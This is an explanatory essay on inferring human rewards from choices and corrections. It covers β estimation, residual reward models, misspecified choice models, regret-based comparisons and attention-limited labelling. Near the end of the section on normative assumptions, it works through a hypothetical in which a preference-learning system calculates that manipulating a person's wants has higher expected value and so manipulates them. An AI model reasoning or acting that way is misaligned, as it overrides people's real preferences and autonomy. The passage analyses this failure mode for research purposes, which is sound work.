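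The example of the two trips has the same ambiguity. If the system could estimate β, it would find that a reward advantage of 2.2 and a β of 0.39 predict that the person chooses the smooth trip 70% of the time. It would conclude that the person strongly prefers smooth trips but often chooses carelessly.

### Deciding whether to learn from a push

Bobu and colleagues also adapted the method to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot has to respond quickly, so it uses a shortcut:

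estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ is how much the robot assumes people mind the effort of pushing.

Suppose someone twists the arm to hold the cup upright, and the robot has a feature for height but not for tilt. The twist also lowers the cup slightly. A gentle push straight down would have lowered it just as much, so the twist looks like a very inefficient way to change the height, and the robot's estimate of β is low. The robot then makes little or no change to its weight on height. Without estimating β, it would conclude that the person wanted the cup lower.

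To decide how low is too low, the researchers used pushes from 12 more people, whom they had told what to correct. The method therefore also needs this calibration data, although later users don't have to provide it.

A third group of 12 people then corrected the robot in four tasks, each with and without the check. In two of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct, and the check significantly reduced the difference between the robot's final behaviour and the behaviour they were trying to teach. When the robot had the feature, the check had no significant effect. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the check, but they didn't find that the robot understood them any better or did the task better overall. One would expect this, since the check only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing.

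If the prior is badly wrong because it omits a feature, the robot goes back to what it would have done without the person's input. At β = 0, every reward function predicts the same behaviour, so the feedback leaves the prior unchanged. If someone pushes the arm away from their face, it may return to its original path. Ignoring the push is better than misunderstanding it only if the original behaviour was acceptable. For collaborative tasks, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification instead. They also suggest switching to a richer set of reward functions when β is low for all the current ones, though this would require more feedback.

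### Learning a correction to a hand-written reward

A neural network offers a richer set of reward functions from the start, and the designer can still use prior knowledge to guide it. In *Residual Reward Models*, the total reward is

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

where s is the situation and a is the robot's action. The prior reward r₀ never changes. It can come from an engineer, from a language model or from demonstrations. The correction r′ is a network trained on comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry model applied to the total reward.

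The method starts from a Gaussian prior centred on r₀, which would add a penalty proportional to the square of the correction to r₀. Enough feedback could then justify a correction of any size. In practice, the researchers drop the penalty and limit the correction to between −1 and 1, which rules out rewards outside that range instead of making them less likely. If r₀ wrongly favours one action over another by 5, the correction can reduce that difference by at most 2, so no amount of feedback will reverse the preference. To prevent this, the method scales down any prior reward that varies too much.

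Keeping r₀, the reward learned from demonstrations, fixed and adding a correction to it worked better than fine-tuning it. A simulated robot's success at pressing a button levelled off at 20% with fine-tuning but reached 100% with the correction. The researchers found that the training signal almost vanished when they switched from demonstrations to comparisons, so the fine-tuned reward stopped changing.

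With a reasonable prior, the method needed much less feedback than PEBBLE, which learns each task from scratch. When the researchers reduced each batch of comparisons from 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the method still succeeded at least 85% of the time with a prior written by an engineer or by GPT-5. In a separate test on two tasks, the prior rewards alone never got above 60%, so the comparisons also contributed to the method's success.

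The researchers then tested deliberately bad priors. With a prior reward of zero everywhere, the robot initially learned more slowly than with PEBBLE, because the new method leaves out the unsupervised practice that PEBBLE begins with. With a prior of random values, it still learned the task. The most extreme test reversed the sign of the engineer's reward, so that the robot initially received more reward for moving away from the button. The method still reached 100% success, and after about 500 comparisons the learned reward predicted almost all preferences correctly. On a door-unlocking task, however, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed prior than with PEBBLE, so it needed more feedback than it would have with no prior.

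A reversed prior is relatively easy to correct because the correction network receives the value of r₀ as an input, and a reversed reward still contains the information that distance to the button matters. The network only has to learn that lower values of r₀ are better. Many wrong priors in practice would be harder to correct because they would track something that has little to do with what the person wants.

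GPT-5 made a more realistic mistake when the researchers asked it to write a reward for a simulated walking robot. It correctly rewarded forward speed, upright posture and height, but added the three rewards together, so a robot that stood still at the right height could collect half the maximum reward. The robot learned more slowly with this prior than with a simpler one that rewarded only an upright posture, because the correction first had to cancel the reward for standing still.

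Correcting a prior also depends on the quality of the labels. The researchers reversed some labels at random in the button task, using another standard method as the baseline. With 10% of labels reversed, the baseline succeeded 16% of the time without the engineer's prior and 99% with it. With 15% reversed, it succeeded 2% of the time without the prior and 46% with it. A good prior therefore offers some protection against bad labels, but the tests don't show whether a set of labels containing errors could still correct a reversed prior.

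Five volunteers also gave 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. The prior in this test was incomplete but not misleading, since it rewarded the robot for moving its hand towards the window. To help with close decisions, the screen showed the volunteers each clip's true total reward, which real users would not have.

The correction network can express far more preferences than Bobu and colleagues' three features can, but only preferences about its inputs. If a user cares about something else, no drop in β will alert the designer, because the network doesn't estimate β.

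## Wrong models of how people choose

Enough real answers can outweigh a wrong prior, as long as it doesn't exclude the truth, because the prior only has the weight of a fixed number of answers. But a wrong choice model distorts how the system interprets every answer, so more feedback repeats the error and increases the system's confidence in the wrong reward.

Suppose an office worker often chooses between a vending machine two minutes away and a canteen six minutes away. They value the canteen meal twice as much as the snack, but they are impatient, and each minute of waiting multiplies the value of food by 0.8. From their desk, the snack is worth 0.8² × 1 = 0.64 and the meal 0.8⁶ × 2 = 0.52. If their choices are Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, they pick the snack 76% of the time.

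An assistant assumes that each minute multiplies the value by 0.95. It can match the 76% only by concluding that the meal is worth 1.07 snacks. Its estimate will typically be 1.07 give or take 0.10 after 10 choices, and give or take 0.01 after 1,000, but the true value is 2. Suppose the assistant can have either one delivered to the desk, and the meal costs more by the equivalent of half a snack. It will order the snack, although the worker would rather have the meal.

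An accurate prior doesn't help for long. If the prior is centred on 2 and counts as much as 20 choices, the estimate falls to about 1.7 after 10 choices and 1.1 after 1,000, so more choices make the estimate worse. Checking the fit, as Bobu and colleagues' robot does, wouldn't reveal the error, because a value of 1.07 fits these choices perfectly. Choices at other distances would reveal it, since no single value for the meal fits all of them with a discount of 0.95. But we can't always separate someone's values from their biases, even with a complete record of their behaviour.

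### Opposite values, same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. This holds even for a system that already knows what the person would do in every situation.

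The example of the smooth and fast trips has at least three explanations of this kind:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | Chance of picking the smooth trip |
|---|---|---|
| The smooth trip, by a margin of 1 | Usually picks the better option (β = 1) | 73% |
| The fast trip, by a margin of 1 | Usually picks the worse option (β = −1) | 73% |
| Neither | Picks the smooth trip 73% of the time out of habit | 73% |

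The choice depends only on the product of β and the reward, so reversing the signs of both leaves the person's behavior unchanged. The people in the first two rows would therefore behave identically in every other situation too, but an assistant that served one of them well would do the opposite of what the other wants.

It is hard to imagine someone who reliably picks the worse option, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more ordinary example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he probably will. Calling makes sense in both cases, even though her reward for winning is positive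 in the first and negative in the second.

An observer could watch what Alice does when she has seen Bob's cards, but that would help only because the observer assumes that she acts sensibly once she has the facts. The observer could also settle the question by looking at the procedure in Alice's head, but would have to know which part of it represents the chance of winning.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and others to show that the possible harm is large. Whatever a system does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the maximum possible loss. A system that assumes nothing about planners can't rule that reward function out.

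### A preference for simple explanations

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three useless explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
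- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits someone's behaviour must be able to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of these three explanations adds only a few lines to that shortest program. Reversing the signs of both a sensible planner and its reward function also takes only a few lines, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes what someone wants from the opposite.

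Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation needs a longer program, one that specifies how large each bias is. For example, people offer more for a product after thinking of an unrelated high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Opinions about which choices are irrational also differ between cultures, and the same person's opinion can change.

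The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but that would build the assumption about people into the language. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't solve the problem, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward.

A system can reject the explanations with reversed signs by making the modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. It still can't reject the explanation that whatever people do is what they want. If that were true, the office worker would have no bias, and an assistant could never help anyone avoid a mistake. To reject this explanation, the system needs some assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that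 people must share many of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational. Asking the person doesn't remove the need for them, since an answer is also behaviour, and the system has to assume that the person is sincere and knows what they want.

These assumptions matter even more if the system can influence people. Suppose it is 99% sure that manipulating a person would leave their real wants unchanged, and sees a 1% chance that they would really want whatever they pursued afterwards. Leaving them alone is worth 10. Manipulating them into pursuing something easy to get is worth 9.95 by their original wants and 20 by the new ones. The expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 20 = 10.05, so the system manipulates them.

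### What unlimited demonstrations guarantee

Since a system has to assume something about how people choose, it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the learned reward becomes useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses this for a system with unlimited demonstrations. It considers three choice models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

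A system that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality still learns a reward that leads to the best behaviour, as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one and every other action has some chance of being chosen. People's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. But the learned reward is only guaranteed to rank all behaviours correctly if the system is wrong about nothing except β. Similarly, a system that assumes maximum causal entropy can be wrong only about the size of the bonus.

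None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions change the environment. For example, with a discount of 0.95, the canteen would be the better choice for the office worker, but they usually go to the vending machine.

Small errors of this kind can do more damage than Skalse and Abate expected. Their paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all behaviours the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the learned reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

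The kitchen bonus from earlier explains why. Suppose a reward function gives 90 for entering the kitchen and −100 for leaving it one step later. For a person with a discount of 0.9 these cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so neither affects their behaviour. If we wrongly assume a discount of 0.91, a visit to the kitchen is worth −1. Amounts of 9,000 and −10,000 also cancel for the person, but the same error of 0.01 then makes a visit worth −100, which may outweigh everything else the person wants.

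A wrong model of the environment causes the same problem. In another of their examples, a person steers across a slippery grid, where pressing "right" moves them right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so a person would press "right" equally often under either one. On a grid without slipping, the second function penalises pressing "right". A system that wrongly assumes no slipping isn't guaranteed to learn the correct function.

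Even if the discount and the environment are right, a tiny error in the predicted behaviour can make the system infer the reverse of a weak preference. With β = 1, someone who prefers the smooth trip by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the fast trip by 0.01 picks the smooth one 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two. The person loses little from this mistake, but the distance doesn't depend on how strong preferences are, so the two still count as exact opposites.

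These are worst cases over every possible reward function, including ones with enormous rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate note that some of the results no longer apply if the system considers only a limited set of reward functions. For example, if only a single event can have a reward, a wrong discount doesn't change which behaviour is best. A structured prior that makes a kitchen bonus of 9,000 very unlikely could therefore protect a system against errors in its choice model, as long as the prior doesn't rule out what the person wants.

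### When a better choice model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a worst case. They proved that when actions can vary continuously, a system can infer a badly wrong reward even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to what the system assumes.

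Hong and colleagues' example amounts to a slider that people can set anywhere from 0 to 1. People who want high values usually set it high, and people who want low values usually set it low. But about once in a million times, people who want the very lowest values set it to almost exactly 0.9. If nobody else favours that exact spot, a setting of 0.9 is strong evidence that the person wants a low value. A system whose model of people omits this habit will infer that they want a high one. This matters only if the demonstrations consist of the actions where people depart from the assumed model, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

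They then proved that under certain conditions the error has a limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations people reach. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour changes the probability of different rewards. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving D lowers that limit to 0.14. More demonstrations don't lower it, because the error comes from the choice model.

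The main condition is that choice probabilities respond smoothly to the reward. Once an action starts to become less likely as some reward rises, it must not become more likely again as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues argue that this condition is natural, since raising the appeal of chocolate never makes a chocolate lover choose vanilla. But they also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

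They also derived upper limits on D for particular biases, but these can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount of 0.9 and a true discount of 0.89, the limit is 9.1. Yet D is only 1.6 even when a person always takes the same action and the model guesses at random among the five.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the formula. In three small grids, simulated people could head for a distant goal or settle for a nearer, less valuable place, with lava in between. The system had to infer the goal's value from the choices of people who were either too impatient or underestimated their chance of slipping. In a spacecraft-landing game, it had to infer the intended landing site from simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In all the tests, small differences between actual and assumed behaviour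 led to small errors in the inferred reward.

In a test with real behaviour, ten people played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a system that assumes skilled pilots would infer that they were aiming for a nearer spot. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players, then gave the system a series of choice models that mixed this program with a skilled pilot. The more the mixture resembled the players, the more accurately the system inferred the intended landing spot.

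This improvement was less likely to backfire than most, because mixing in the players' own behaviour corrects all their biases at once. A researcher who improves a choice model usually corrects only one bias, which could make the results worse if that bias was partly cancelling another.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues compare rewards by their parameters, so 0.01 and −0.01 count as nearly equal even though they lead to opposite behaviour. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the demonstrations best, which is rarely true. That assumption was reasonable in the experiments because the reward had a single unknown number, which meant it could not include a kitchen bonus.

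The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The office example also has only one unknown, so a small error in the discount does little harm. An assistant that assumed 0.81 instead of 0.8 would value the meal at 1.91 snacks instead of 2. A narrow family of reward functions can reduce the damage from a wrong choice model as well as the number of labels needed. A flexible neural network leaves far more room for errors like the kitchen bonus.

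### Summed reward and regret

For comparisons between clips of behaviour, most researchers assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. This is the summed-reward model, and Hejna and Sadigh's robots used it. An alternative is that people prefer the clip with better decisions. Its formula uses regret, which is how much each action reduces the best total the person could still reach:

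regret = Σ (best total available before the action − best total available after it)

Both models put the difference between the clips through the Bradley-Terry curve. They can give opposite predictions in a driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, in which each move costs 1, a coin is worth 1 and reaching the goal is worth 50. Suppose the car starts five moves from the goal, and each clip shows three moves:

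| Clip | Total reward | Best final total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away from the goal and picks up a coin | −2 | 40 | 5 |
| Drives towards the goal | −3 | 45 | 0 |

With β = 1, the summed-reward model predicts that 73% of people prefer the first clip, and the regret model predicts that 99% prefer the second. If people judge by regret but the system assumes summed reward, and the coin's value is the only unknown, the system will fit their dislike of the clip with the coin by estimating the coin's value at −5 instead of 1. More labels of this kind will only reinforce that estimate.

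Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Knox and others that compared the two models on people's real choices. The regret model fitted the choices better, and the rewards learned with it were closer to what people wanted.

In principle, the regret model can also reduce the number of labels needed. Although neither clip in the table reaches the goal, under this model the answer is evidence that the goal is worth heading for, whereas under the summed-reward model it gives no information about the goal. However, the system must work out the best possible behaviour for every reward function it considers, which takes far more computation. Some newer methods avoid this by learning the behaviour directly from the comparisons.

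Actions in the 2022 study had predictable results, so it could not show how people judge luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore distinguish a third model, in which people compare how much each clip improved the driver's prospects. If a driver takes a foolish risk in a tunnel and by luck comes out beside the goal, this model predicts that people will prefer that driver to a careful one, while the regret model predicts the opposite.

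For most chatbots the distinction makes no difference, because each reply counts as a single action. It will matter more for agents that people judge over many steps.

A developer can also train people to answer as the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula. As described earlier, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people can learn to follow either model closely. A developer might do this even knowing exactly how people naturally choose, because another model may allow a simpler algorithm or require fewer labels. But training also takes people's time, and it didn't carry over to a new task. If each task needs its own training session, the developer has to subtract that time from whatever the better fit saves.

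People also change their answers for reasons no choice model covers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

### Learning the biases as well

A system could also try to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. The obvious method is to watch people pursue a reward the researchers already know. For example, researchers could offer the office worker known sums of money after known delays, estimate a discount of 0.8 from their choices, and then infer from the original lunch choices that the meal is worth 2. The experiments with gambles were similar, since the researchers fixed the reward in dollars.

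This works only if the worker is as impatient about money as about lunch. The difference between chocolate and wine suggests that biases can vary even between similar products. The method also needs extra feedback, which saves work later only if the same biases apply to many other tasks or people.

A less demanding method is to collect demonstrations of several similar tasks and assume that the person has the same biases in all of them. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and others tried this in 2019 and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this difficulty. Hong and colleagues also describe a paper from about the same time in which the planner starts close to Boltzmann rationality and then adapts to a person's systematic mistakes. This starting point rules out the reversed signs, but it also assumes that people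 are not too far from rational.

Other researchers have listed a few biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overvaluing the present, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. Like a short list of features, a short list of biases reduces the number of unknowns but may leave out something that matters.

Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Chan and others that a person with a known bias can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational person, much as comparisons with Boltzmann noise reveal more than comparisons without noise.

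### People who are still finding out what they like

All the choice models so far assume that people's tendencies stay the same while the system watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still learning what they like, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The system sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

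More feedback can correct the error here, because the person's behaviour changes. Suppose someone prefers thrillers to comedies by 1 but picks at random for the first 50 films. After that, they choose thrillers 73% of the time. A system that treats all the choices alike will estimate the gap as 0.47 after 100 films and 0.94 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that averaging over all the choices like this works in general if the person's choices settle into Boltzmann rationality quickly enough and the system has the right β. The average error then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely picks some options, because the system learns about an option only when the person picks it.

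They also consider a weaker assumption, that the person's average loss from poor choices eventually falls to zero. The system can then learn which option is best by copying the person's last choice, and will do almost as well as the person. But it can't learn how much better that option is, just as the viewer who watches only thrillers gives no direct evidence about documentaries.

Boltzmann rationality gives the stronger result because it assumes that people keep making informative mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this model is not a realistic account of human limitations, and they prove theorems but report no experiments on people.

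### Differences that people overlook

People may also find some pairs of options much harder to compare than others. If 50% of people prefer each of two answers, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the answers are equally good. But one of them may contain a serious error that most people don't notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by letting β vary from pair to pair:

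log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (reward of A − reward of B)

Here β is how much people attend to the difference in quality, and η is any bias unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people judge each pair correctly. In Xing's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The percentages below are for one of the settings where Xing confirmed the reversal.

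| Pair | True difference | Attention (β) | People who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. It ranks B above A because B beats C so often. B may do so only because B and C have the same format and are easy to compare. Collecting more labels this way would not change the ranking.

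Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C should sum to the log-odds for A over C. Here the first two are 0.4 and 2.0, but the third is 0.4 rather than 2.4. The model is therefore wrong, but we can't tell from this how it is wrong. Xing proves that ordinary comparisons can't separate reward, attention and unrelated pulls, so many different rewards fit equally well. A prior could favour one of them, but we couldn't use the labels to check whether it was right.

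Low attention also increases the number of labels needed. When the true difference between two answers is 1, any method needs at least 4 labels to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error if β is 1, and at least 325 if β is 0.1. Helping people notice the difference could therefore save far more labels than choosing questions cleverly. Merker and colleagues tried to do this with explanations that direct people to a particular feature.

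Xing looked for the same inconsistency in about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 74 pairs of chatbots. The inconsistency accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry model were right, chance alone would produce an average of 2.5%. The difference is statistically significant, but the misfit is small, at about 0.003 bits per vote, and the result was no longer clearly significant when ties counted as half a win. Uneven attention is only one possible cause, because the votes combine many people and many kinds of question.

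A separate experiment suggests that response times are an easy-to-collect source of extra information. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some people were six times as sensitive as others to the difference in closeness. A single answer contained almost no information about the size of that difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

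Companies that collect comparisons usually record these response times already, so using them would take no extra work from respondents. But the experiment was about angles, not preferences, and all the relevant information was visible on the screen. Someone who misses an error in a fluent answer may decide just as quickly as someone who has found one.
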